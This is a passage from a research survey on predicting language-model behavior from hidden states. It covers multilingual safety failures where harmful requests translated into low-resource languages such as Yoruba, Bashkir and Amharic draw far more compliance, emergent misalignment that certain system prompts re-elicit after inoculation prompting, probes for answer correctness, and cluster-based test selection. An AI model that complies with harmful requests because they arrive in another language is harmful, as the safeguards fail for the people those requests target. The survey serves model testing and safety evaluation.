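Yoruba, a West African language, was the clear exception. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba but only 1.9% in English. The researchers attribute the models' failures to refuse translated requests to poor separation between the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. Outside English, the two groups lay closer together, and the harmful requests that the models accepted lay between them.

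### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was also the only one of the 14 languages with very little text and software available. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) examined whether Yoruba was a special case by translating the same prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeating the tests on Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the compliance rate and the silhouette score for the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Rank 1 is the lowest value in each column.

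| Language | Compliance rate | Silhouette score | Ranks | Squared difference of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | 1 and 5 | 16 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 4 and 1 | 9 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 5 and 2 | 9 |

The silhouette score of a single prompt is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other prompts in its group and b is its average distance to the prompts in the other group. A language's score is the average over its prompts. In English, a typical prompt is about 36% closer to its own group than to the other. In Bashkir it is only about 5% closer, so a clustering algorithm would have little chance of finding the harmful prompts.

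The two measures move in opposite directions, which Spearman's rank correlation expresses as a number between −1 and 1:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / [n × (n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a language's two ranks and n is the number of languages. The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ is 1 − 228/120, or −0.9.

With only five languages, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about 8% of the time, because 10 of the 120 possible orderings give a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction. All five points also come from one model.

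Wang and colleagues' results for three other models allow the same calculation across English, German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. The correlation is −1.0 for Gemma-2-9B, −0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Yoruba doesn't fit the pattern in Qwen or Llama. In Llama, its silhouette score is 0.317, well above the 0.218 for German, although the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. So a language can have a moderate silhouette score and still be unsafe, though a low score may be a warning sign.

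Ivanova also found that directions computed from the poorly aligned languages, Bashkir and Tajik, did not reliably affect refusal in any language. One possible reason is that the model rarely refuses in these two languages, which leaves little refusal to measure. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where she took her measurements, but resembled it most around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction was closest to the English one around layers 20 to 25. A tester who picks one layer using English prompts may therefore miss a signal at another layer.

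### Whether the translations mean the same thing

The comparison assumes that translation preserves meaning. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her non-native knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she is least confident about Bashkir. If a translation garbles a dangerous request, the model may have nothing to refuse, and its hidden state would also look less harmful. Bad translations alone could therefore produce both high compliance and poor separation.

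A larger study makes this explanation less likely for some languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended the prompts of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages. They translated each prompt back into English and used an embedding model to score its similarity to the original from 0 to 100. The table compares three languages with similar scores and shows how often each model refused harmful requests.

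| Language | Similarity after translating back | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (original) | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| Korean | 92.7 | 77.3% | 88.3% | 50.5% |
| Swahili | 92.4 | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Amharic | 92.1 | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |

The Korean and Amharic translations are about equally good by this measure, but Qwen2.5-7B refuses 77.3% of the Korean prompts and 4.4% of the Amharic ones. Similarity scores don't measure whether a prompt sounds natural to a native speaker, but a difference in translation quality too small to show up in the scores is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The table also shows that a class can be fairly uniform for one model and badly mixed for another. For example, Gemma treats English and Swahili requests much more similarly than Qwen does.

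The choice of judge also affects the results. For the Yoruba prompts, Wang and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B complied with 56.6%, while Aziz and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, found that only 33.4% drew no refusal. When people checked 600 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, they found 32 responses wrongly marked as refusals and 13 missed refusals, so this judge probably makes the models look somewhat safer than they are.

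A confused reply can also distort the results. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared how often models gave harmful replies in English and Yoruba. The rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while the rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell slightly. Aya 101 understood so little Yoruba that its rate was 35 percentage points lower than in English, which made it seem much safer. A tester should therefore record whether the model understood the request as well as whether it refused.

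### Whether the harm signal survives translation

Aziz and colleagues found that the three models they tested refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with abundant online text, but 43.9% in six with very little. To test whether the models had failed to detect the harm, they computed a harmfulness direction from the ten well-resourced languages and scored prompts in the other languages along it.

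The AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was above 0.85 for most languages, including several in which the models seldom refused. The models therefore often had information about harm that didn't lead to a refusal.

Harmful prompts scored lower in the poorly resourced languages, which affects how a tester should draw classes. Suppose harmful prompts score about 6 in English and 3 in Swahili, while harmless ones score 0 and −1. Within each language, the two kinds are easy to tell apart. If the tester sets a separate cutoff for each language, the harmful English and Swahili prompts end up in one class, even though the model refuses the English ones and accepts the Swahili ones. A single cutoff of 4 for both languages would separate them, which fits the model's behavior better.

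Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a much weaker signal in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They computed a direction from harmless to harmful prompts in each language, then calculated how much of the English direction it retained:

retained share = (E · T) / (E · E)

E is the English direction and T is the direction in the other language. The share is E·T divided by E·E, so if E is (4, 0) and T is (1, 3), the share is 4/16, or 25%. In the main results, the share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and 27% in the other, Swahili in Llama. For literal translations, the share was negative in six combinations, which means harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction.

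These negative values conflict with the high AUCs, because a direction that separates the groups well must give harmful prompts the higher scores. The two studies used different prompts. Oppong and colleagues also took their direction from English alone and reported their main results at layer 16 for every model, while Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages and chose a layer for each model. Aziz and colleagues drew their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so part of their AUC may reflect a difference in style that remains after translation. Oppong and colleagues didn't measure replies, so their results can't show whether a low share predicts compliance.

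Other evidence supports parts of both accounts. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages in three models and found that harmful and harmless prompts were less separated in low-resource languages. Swahili had both unusually low separation and high compliance.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, however, found that the middle layers of Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, represent harm similarly across languages. At layer 11 of 19, the model's harm directions in English and five Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. A probe for the prompt's language was 99.6% accurate near the start of the network, 40% at layer 11 and 96% near the end; random guessing would be 17% accurate.

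Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its 128 sub-networks, called experts, and this routing differs more between languages near the output. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts whose use was most closely related to harm in English were also among the top ten for each Indian language, but near the output at most two were. Kompella and Mahajan found the same change in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. In such models, a tester who groups prompts by their middle layers would probably put a request and its translations in the same group, while grouping by later layers or by the choice of experts might separate them.

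### An alignment index for ordinary questions

Translation also changes answers to harmless questions. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model is more likely to answer a translated question correctly if its hidden states for that question match those for the English version. They used multiple-choice questions about reading comprehension, story endings, and causes and effects in 24 languages other than English.

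Their Discriminative Alignment Index is 0 or 1 for each question. In their example, the story "I am a cat" has two possible endings, "Meow" and "Woof". The researchers combine the story with each ending in English and French, take the hidden state of the last token at a given layer, and compute cosine similarities between the English and French states. Two pairs match (meow with "miaou" and woof with "ouaf"), and two don't. The index is 1 if both matching pairs are more similar than both mismatched ones.

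A question with two options can easily pass by luck, since it would pass one time in six if the four similarities were in random order. A stricter version of the test also requires the matching pairs to be more similar than the two endings in one language are to each other. At layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, 92.9% of the Hindi stories passed the original test but only 64.9% passed the stricter one.

The researchers compared questions the model answered correctly in both languages with questions it answered correctly only in English. They used both versions of the index and a third measure that compares each question with all the others, and calculated each one at the layer where alignment was highest. In 30 of 33 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, alignment was more common among the questions answered correctly in both languages, but only 8 of the differences were statistically significant. The median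 difference was about 4 percentage points.

Even the largest difference, 14.4 points for German reading questions, would give a tester classes that predict failure only weakly. The model answered 586 of these questions correctly in both languages and 137 only in English. If 60% of the 586 were aligned, 45.6% of the 137 would be. The failure rate would then be about 15% in the aligned class and 24% in the other, and the division would explain only about 1% of the variance in outcomes.

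Alignment seems to predict a model's overall performance in a language better than it predicts the model's answers to single questions. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) covered 44 languages and found that alignment with English correlated well with performance on topic classification and reading comprehension. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied how well examples in one language help a model with tasks in another, and found that internal alignment was a much better predictor than linguistic similarity. A tester could therefore use alignment to decide which languages to test most heavily.

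### Replacing a hidden state with its English counterpart

Something else, such as a difficult question, could cause both weak alignment and wrong answers. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which Liu and Chu applied to reworded prompts. They took questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in English but not in another language. While the model processed the translated version, they replaced one token's hidden state with the hidden state from the English version at the same layer, then checked whether the answer changed.

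There were 148 such reading questions in Italian. Replacing the hidden state of the second-to-last token at layer 14 with the one from the matching English question corrected 102 of them, or 68.9%. To test whether the English hidden state was just supplying the letter of the right answer, the researchers also copied hidden states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. These corrected 61 fewer questions, a difference of 41.2 percentage points, so much of the improvement depended on the content of the matching question.

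The effect of patching depended on the layer. At the second-to-last token, patching early or late layers had little effect, in the late layers apparently because the model had already computed its answer. At the last token, patching the final layer corrected almost every question, but only because it copied the English answer. Other languages showed a similar benefit from matching text in some middle layers. These results suggest that many of the errors come from differences between the English and translated hidden states in the middle of the network. The results come from one model and multiple-choice questions, so they may not apply to long replies.

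### Consistency across languages

A tester who wants to use one question in place of all its translations needs to know how often the answers agree. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, ranked the options of each multiple-choice question by the probability a model gave them. They defined the consistency of two languages as the Spearman correlation between these ranks over all the questions, so 1 means the model always ranks the options in the same order in both languages.

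Qwen2.5-3B had an average consistency of only 0.28 on reading questions in 122 languages. When it answered a question correctly in one language, it also answered correctly in a second language 60% of the time on average. Its overall accuracy was 52%, so a correct answer in one language made a correct answer in another only slightly more likely.

Lim and colleagues then used the logit lens to compare how strongly the hidden states favored answers in the prompt's language and the same answers in English, which is closest to the space that the languages share. Models were generally less accurate and less consistent in languages where their hidden states leaned further from English. On the reading questions, the correlation between this lean and consistency was −0.4 for Qwen2.5-3B, −0.2 for the 7B model and zero for the 32B model. On a test of everyday reasoning in ten languages, it was about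 −0.9 for all three.

Larger models also kept the languages further apart. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the hidden states of translated questions mostly came together between layers 18 and 38, although Yoruba remained separate. In the 27-billion-parameter version, they overlapped only partially. A large model may process two languages differently and still answer correctly in both, so separation by language is not always a sign of failure.

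Some errors arise only after a model's representations of the same request in different languages have converged. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model whose late layers ranked the correct fact highly in English but failed to convert it into the language of the question. Classes based on the middle layers would probably miss this kind of error.

### Language as part of the class

A class defined by meaning alone would merge all these translations. That is right for a requirement class, because the specification demands the same behavior in every language, but wrong for choosing which prompts can stand for others. Qwen2.5-7B refuses 89.5% of harmful requests in English and 4.4% in Amharic, so a single English test would usually pass and miss the failures in Amharic. If the class contains equal numbers of English and Amharic requests, splitting it by language explains about 73% of the variance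 in refusals.

Hidden states can distinguish at least some of these prompts by their poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, lower harm scores or weak alignment with English. But a tester can see that a prompt is in Amharic without reading hidden states. Reading them is worth the extra work only if it identifies risky languages before anyone has tested them, or which prompts within a language are most likely to fail. The study by Ravisankar and colleagues provides some evidence that hidden states can help distinguish prompts within a language, since it compares questions in the same language, but the differences it found are small.

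## Hidden states against text features as predictors of behavior

Several studies have tested whether hidden states predict a model's behavior better than a text baseline, a predictor that uses only the prompt's text. Hidden states usually do better when the outcome is the model's choice, such as whether to refuse. Results are more mixed when the outcome depends on whether the model can answer correctly. Most of these studies score prompts instead of sorting them into classes, but a tester can turn scores into classes with fixed cutoffs.

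### System prompts that bring back a suppressed behavior

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialized set of examples. If the examples contain bad medical or financial advice, the model may also start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. One countermeasure is inoculation prompting, in which developers put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." before every example and leave it out after training. The model then mostly behaves well, but some system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request) bring the bad behavior back, and even "You write secure code" can do this.

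Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether hidden states predict which system prompts have this effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on five sets of bad advice and tried 18 system prompts on each resulting model. On average, the 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

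For each system prompt, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token before the reply and computed its cosine similarity to the average hidden state of the fine-tuning examples. As a text baseline, they used the embedding model BGE to measure the similarity between the system prompt and the inoculation prompt. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned models to answer in capital letters, used "You always capitalize your responses." as the inoculation prompt, and tested 20 system prompts. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and how often the behavior came back.

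| Behavior | Model | Hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The system prompts suggest why text embeddings failed on capital letters. "Do not write in uppercase" is about the same topic as the inoculation prompt but asks for the opposite. "Write like a royal herald" doesn't mention capitals but may well lead to them. A stronger text baseline might handle both cases. For example, a tester could ask another language model which of the 20 instructions would produce capital letters.

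The choice of layer may also have favored the hidden states. The researchers used the layer with the highest correlation, which was layer 16 or 32 for misalignment and layer 27 or 47 for capital letters, depending on the model. Some layers will correlate well by chance, and the researchers had no similar choice to make for the text baseline. They describe the prompts in their layer search as held out, but their appendix lists only one set of prompts for each behavior, so the search may have used the same prompts as the final results.

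The correlations also come from only 18 prompts. At that sample size, a single correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.96, and one of 0.67 has an interval of about 0.30 to 0.87. The reported values are averages over several fine-tuned models, but each average uses the same few prompts.

The result is also correlational, as Kwon and colleagues point out. They didn't change the hidden states to see whether this would bring the behavior back. A system prompt that asks for bad advice might cause bad answers and, separately, a hidden state like those of the bad-advice examples. A tester can predict failures without knowing the cause, but then has less reason to expect the predictions to hold for new kinds of prompts.

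### Physics questions with an irrelevant detail

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) studied how irrelevant details affect a model's confidence. They built families of four physics questions that differ in one detail and have the same answer. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and mentions that the laboratory floor has an area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 square meters. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but it gave this answer 2.8 times as much probability with the smallest floor as with the largest.

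The researchers call a family sensitive if the probability of the correct answer falls by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first version and any other. A family can therefore be sensitive even if the model's answer never changes. Half of the 140 labeled families were sensitive in Qwen2.5-7B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, with 25 families sensitive in both. A predictor that uses only the text would give a family the same score for both models unless the tester trained it separately for each.

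They measured predictions with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the same as the AUC in the translation studies. For every possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of sensitive families that the predictor flags against the share of stable families that it flags by mistake. To calculate the area, a researcher pairs every sensitive family with every stable one and counts a pair as in the right order if the sensitive family scores higher:

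AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two sensitive families score 0.9 and 0.6, and two stable ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The sensitive family scores higher in three of the four sensitive-stable pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The measure doesn't depend on a cutoff or on how common sensitive families are.

Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions of each question. They tested it on each of 135 families (70 sensitive and 65 stable) after training it on the other 134. The table compares the probe with several predictors that don't use the hidden states of later layers.

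| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states at layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Model's uncertainty about its next token | 0.727 |
| Comparing the model's outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| Word counts | 0.651 |
| Input embeddings, before the first layer | 0.567 |
| Another language model's judgment | 0.480 |

The score for word counts is below the 95% interval for the hidden states, which is 0.675 to 0.838. The scores for the hidden states and the model's uncertainty are much closer. They differ by 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so either could be the better predictor. Calculating the uncertainty requires the model's token probabilities but not its hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the token embeddings before any processing gave the best score, so the researchers do not claim that hidden states help in that model.

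They also fixed the weights of a layer-16 probe and tested it on 15 families that they built afterwards. The AUROC was 0.820, but this may not be strong evidence that the probe works on new questions, because it could have scored above chance just by distinguishing the two types of family in the test. Ten families restate a quantity in other units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW, and 8 of these were sensitive. The other five add an irrelevant quantity with the same units as the answer, and 2 of these were sensitive.

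The 10 sensitive and 5 stable families form 50 pairs, of which the probe ordered 41 correctly (0.820). Within each type, it ordered 11 of 16 pairs (0.6875) and 4 of 6 (0.667) correctly. Between types, it ordered 26 of 28 correctly, but ranking every family with restated units above every family with an added quantity would get 24 of those 28 right. Much of the 0.820 may therefore come from recognizing the type of question, which is visible in the text.

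### Refusing and answering correctly

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared a choice the model makes with a fact it may lack. He asked models 784 factual questions, many about events after their training data ends, and sorted the replies into correct answers, refusals and confabulations (confident wrong answers). He then trained probes on the hidden state at the last token before the reply and compared them with the strongest of four text baselines, which used word counts or features such as length, the year mentioned, the topic and the expected difficulty.

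The table shows the accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B. The second column is the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome.

| What the probe predicts | Always the more common outcome | Best text baseline | Hidden states | Gain over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or confabulation | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 points |
| The same, recent events only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | 9.6 points |
| Correct or not | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 points |
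| Correct or not, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

The probe for correctness beats the simple guess by 12 points, but a text baseline gets most of that gain from the question alone. Without that baseline, the probe would have seemed successful.

Kazei attributes the difference to what the model has to compute. When a model refuses, something in its hidden states must lead to the refusal. Whether its answer is correct depends on the world, and the model doesn't need to represent this. A model that has learned a wrong date may process the question just as it would if it had learned the right one. A probe can then detect the model's uncertainty, but not an error the model makes without uncertainty.

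The gain for refusals was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it didn't answer correctly, which probably made its refusals easy to predict from the text.

Llama is also an exception for correctness. On balanced samples from the trivia sets PopQA and TriviaQA, its hidden states predicted correctness better than text features did, by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the gain remained when Kazei left out refusals. He suggests that it comes from a stage of Llama 3's training that taught the model to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. Model size probably doesn't explain the gain, since it was only 5.8 points on PopQA for the larger Qwen3-4B.

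### Correctness in larger models

These models have at most 4 billion parameters. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer questions correctly. They computed a correctness direction from each model's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, using trivia questions it had answered correctly and wrongly. Their text baseline was a classifier trained on OpenAI embeddings of the same questions. They tested both on other kinds of questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

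| Test questions | Hidden states | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Math word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Text classifiers predicted a model's success slightly better than classifiers using its hidden states when the test questions were similar to the training questions. A text classifier can learn which topics a model is bad at, but this is little help with new topics, where hidden states usually had the advantage. Neither method could predict success on math word problems after training on trivia questions.

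The individual scores fit the idea that the direction measures doubt. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" scored at the low end, but a question about A. A. Milne's year of birth scored high for Mistral 7B, which answered 1892 instead of 1882.

Probes can predict a model's success in mathematics if they are trained on mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on hidden states from the last few tokens before the reply and chose the layer and position by cross-validation on the training questions. The probes predicted Qwen2.5-Math-7B's success with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for word counts. On programming problems, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 0.90, compared with 0.84 for word counts.

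The hidden states became less informative when the model reasoned for longer. When the researchers raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC of predictions from word counts also fell, from 0.68 to 0.58. At higher effort, the outcome presumably depends more on the reasoning itself, which hasn't happened yet when the probe makes its prediction. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

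The comparison also depends on the strength of the text baseline. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that, on all six datasets, hidden states predicted the success of a model's reasoning better than BERT, an older language model, did from the text alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds a fine-tuned language model as a text baseline and concludes that hidden states didn't beat every predictor based on the visible text.

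### Ranking paraphrases of one request

The studies of correctness compare different questions, but an equivalence class may consist of many wordings of one request. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a set and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the models' replies with its own. Llama-2-70B-chat's average win rate was 54.9% with the best wording of each request and 9.4% with the worst.

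To test whether the worst wording of a prompt could be identified in advance, the researchers trained a small neural network on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-chat to pick the better of two paraphrases. It was right about half the time, no better than chance, both for new paraphrases of familiar requests and for new requests. How predictable a wording was to the model also had no consistent relation to the quality of the reply. When asked which of two prompts would lead to a better reply, the model chose correctly 50.05% of the time. Different models rarely did worst on the same paraphrase, so a fixed list of bad wordings wouldn't have helped either.

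Some of the difference between paraphrases may be chance. The best and worst of eleven noisy scores differ even if wording has no effect, and no predictor could rank paraphrases by that noise. The models are also old, and Cao and colleagues ran the probe on only one of them. Still, the result suggests that predicting which of two questions is harder for a model is much easier than predicting which of two wordings will go worse. Hidden states may then help a tester choose which requests to test, but the tester still has to try several wordings to choose one.

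### When the hidden state is almost the decision

A prediction of refusal can be accurate without saving much testing. At the last token before the reply, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a fixed matrix to get the scores for the first word, and a linear probe on that hidden state does nearly the same calculation. If a model's refusals nearly always start with the same words, the probe is mostly predicting the reply's first word, which makes the prediction of refusal nearly circular.

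Kazei's probe for Qwen3-1.7B worked best at the last layer, and the ten tokens most strongly associated with its refusal direction are all forms of "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin with phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

To get this hidden state, a tester has to run the model on the whole prompt. Generating the first word then takes almost no extra computation. Stopping a 300-token reply after ten tokens avoids about 97% of the generation. The tester can look for refusal phrases in those ten tokens without a probe, labeled examples or access to hidden states. A text baseline, by contrast, can sort prompts before the model has processed any of them.

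However, the first word doesn't determine the whole reply. When Kazei pushed the hidden states of 30 wrongly answered questions far enough along the refusal direction, every reply opened like a refusal, but only 30% went on to refuse. Forcing the model to start with the same words had about the same effect. As in the reply inversion test, the hidden state may mainly reflect the opening words, which a tester could learn more easily by generating them.

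The physics study has a similar problem, because the model computes the outcome, the probability of the correct answer, starting from the same hidden state that the probe reads. The probe with an AUROC of 0.760 also needs all four versions of a question, and a tester who has run the model on all four and knows the correct answer can measure the change in probability directly. A probe that uses only one version reached 0.747, so it would avoid three of the four runs with little loss in AUROC.

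Predicting an outcome saves more work when the outcome takes a lot of work to measure. Correctness does when a person has to check each answer. To measure misalignment in one model, Kwon and colleagues generated 400 replies for each system prompt and had another language model judge them. Their hidden states required no replies and came from different questions, so they weren't simply the first step of the replies being judged. Predictions of refusal are also less circular when they use hidden states from an earlier position, such as the end of the request, because those states reflect harmfulness more than the decision to refuse.

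### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should choose the layer and token position before they see the test results. In the physics study, with 70 sensitive and 65 stable families, the AUROC of a useless predictor varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the best of 28 independent useless predictors would score about 0.60 on average. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so picking the best layer inflates the score by less than this, but the reported interval doesn't correct for the inflation. Kazei warns that gains of about two points may come from this kind of selection, so his 2.4-point gain for correctness is weak evidence of a real improvement. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing each model's layer on 10,000 trivia questions that they used for nothing else.

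The text baseline should be as strong as a tester could realistically build. It should learn from the same labeled prompts as the probe, preferably with a good embedding model or a fine-tuned language model. Comparing probes with random guessing proves little, since a simple classifier based on word counts did about as well as the harmful-prompt probes that Wang and colleagues tested. A probe that uses hidden states from just before the reply should also have a baseline that uses the first few words of the reply or the model's token probabilities.

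The test prompts should have wordings that neither predictor has seen in training. Mishra and colleagues kept all four versions of a question together, but 71% of the test families still shared a template group with training families. When they held out whole areas of physics instead, the probe scored 0.750. The same procedure with randomly shuffled labels averaged 0.734, so the result doesn't show that the probe works in a new area.

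The comparison also needs enough prompts. Confidence intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference of 0.033 between the scores of hidden states and the model's uncertainty would take roughly 1,400 families instead of 135. Scoring both predictors on the same prompts, as the physics study did, makes the comparison more precise.

Finally, a tester should compare the classes the predictors produce, because a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better classes. In the physics study, hidden states had a higher AUROC than the model's uncertainty. But at cutoffs that wrongly flagged 10% of stable families, hidden states caught 29% of the sensitive families, while uncertainty caught 36%. Dividing the families at these cutoffs explains only about 5% of the variance in sensitivity with hidden states and 9% with uncertainty.

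## Selecting tests from internal states: clusters and neuron coverage

Software testing researchers have used the internal values of neural networks to choose test inputs and to judge test suites. AcTracer, a method for language models, clusters prompts by their hidden states and estimates a model's average score from a few graded replies per cluster. It usually gave better estimates than the methods it was compared with, but the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the hidden states. Neuron coverage, an older measure, counts how many of a network's neurons a test suite activates. It can distinguish a varied test suite from a repetitive one, but it barely depends on whether the inputs cause errors.

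### How AcTracer picks prompts to grade

Grading a model's replies often costs more than generating them, especially when an expert has to read each one. Active testing reduces this cost by using the grades so far to decide which reply to grade next. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *AcTracer*, designed a version for language models that needs no training data. In the 2025 revision, it has six steps:

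1. Run the model on every prompt and save one hidden state for each, from a middle layer (such as layer 16 of 32) just before the first token of the reply.
2. Shorten these vectors with PCA.
3. Group them with balanced k-means, a variant of k-means that puts the same number of prompts in every cluster.
4. Repeat the clustering with different numbers of clusters and choose the number at the "elbow" described below.
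5. Grade two replies from each cluster, then keep choosing the cluster where another grade should improve the estimate most.
6. Within that cluster, grade the reply that makes the graded sample most similar to the whole cluster in the model's confidence.

The elbow is a point on the curve of inertia against the number of clusters. Inertia is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors and their cluster centers. It falls as the number of clusters grows and reaches zero when every prompt has its own cluster, so choosing the number with the lowest inertia would leave the prompts ungrouped. Suppose inertia is 100 with one cluster, 60 with two, 35 with three, 31 with four and 29 with five. The curve bends most sharply at three, after which extra clusters reduce inertia only slightly, so AcTracer would choose three.

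To choose a cluster in step 5, AcTracer calculates a priority for each one:

priority = (w / T) × (s + 2β / √T)

Here w is the cluster's share of the prompts, T is the number of replies already graded in it, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and β is a constant that depends on the total number of replies the tester can grade. Clusters with mixed results get more tests because their averages are harder to estimate. The term with β allows a cluster to be chosen for more tests even if its first two replies happen to get the same grade, which makes s zero.

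Confidence in step 6 means the probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. AcTracer can summarize it in four ways, such as the average over the reply or the value for the first token, and uses whichever spreads the prompts out most. The choice matters because some summaries are almost constant. On one dataset, Llama 2's first-token confidence was below 0.006 for every question.

AcTracer reduces the number of replies the tester has to grade, but the tester usually still has to generate a reply to every prompt because most of these summaries require the whole reply.

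### The stratified estimate

Statisticians call this approach stratified sampling. The tester divides a population into groups (strata), samples each group separately and combines the group averages according to the groups' sizes:

estimate = Σ (N_k / N) × m_k

N_k is the number of prompts in cluster k, N is the total number of prompts, and m_k is the average score of the graded replies in that cluster.

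Suppose AcTracer divides a very large set of prompts into two equal clusters. The model answers 90% of the prompts in cluster A correctly and 50% of those in cluster B, so its true score is 70%. A tester who can grade only 32 replies grades 12 from A, of which 11 are correct, and 20 from B, of which 10 are correct. The estimate is 0.5 × 11/12 + 0.5 × 10/20, or 70.8%. Dividing the 21 correct replies by 32 would give 65.6%, which is too low because more of the graded replies came from the harder cluster.

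The division into 12 and 20 is best for these clusters because the ideal number of tests is proportional to a cluster's size times the standard deviation of its grades, which is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 in A and √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 in B. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate, a measure of its typical error, for three ways of using the 32 grades.

| Use of the 32 grades | Typical error |
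|---|---|
| Random choice from all prompts | 8.1 points |
| 16 in each cluster | 7.3 points |
| 12 in A and 20 in B | 7.1 points |

Most of the improvement comes from having clusters with different scores, and the unequal division adds only a little. When the number of tests is proportional to cluster size, the variance of the estimate is the variance under random choice multiplied by 1 minus the share of the variance in outcomes that the clusters explain. The clusters in this example explain 19%, so 81 stratified tests give as precise an estimate as 100 random ones. If clusters explained only 5%, as the cutoffs on hidden states did in the physics study, they would save 5 tests in 100.

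### How accurate the estimates were

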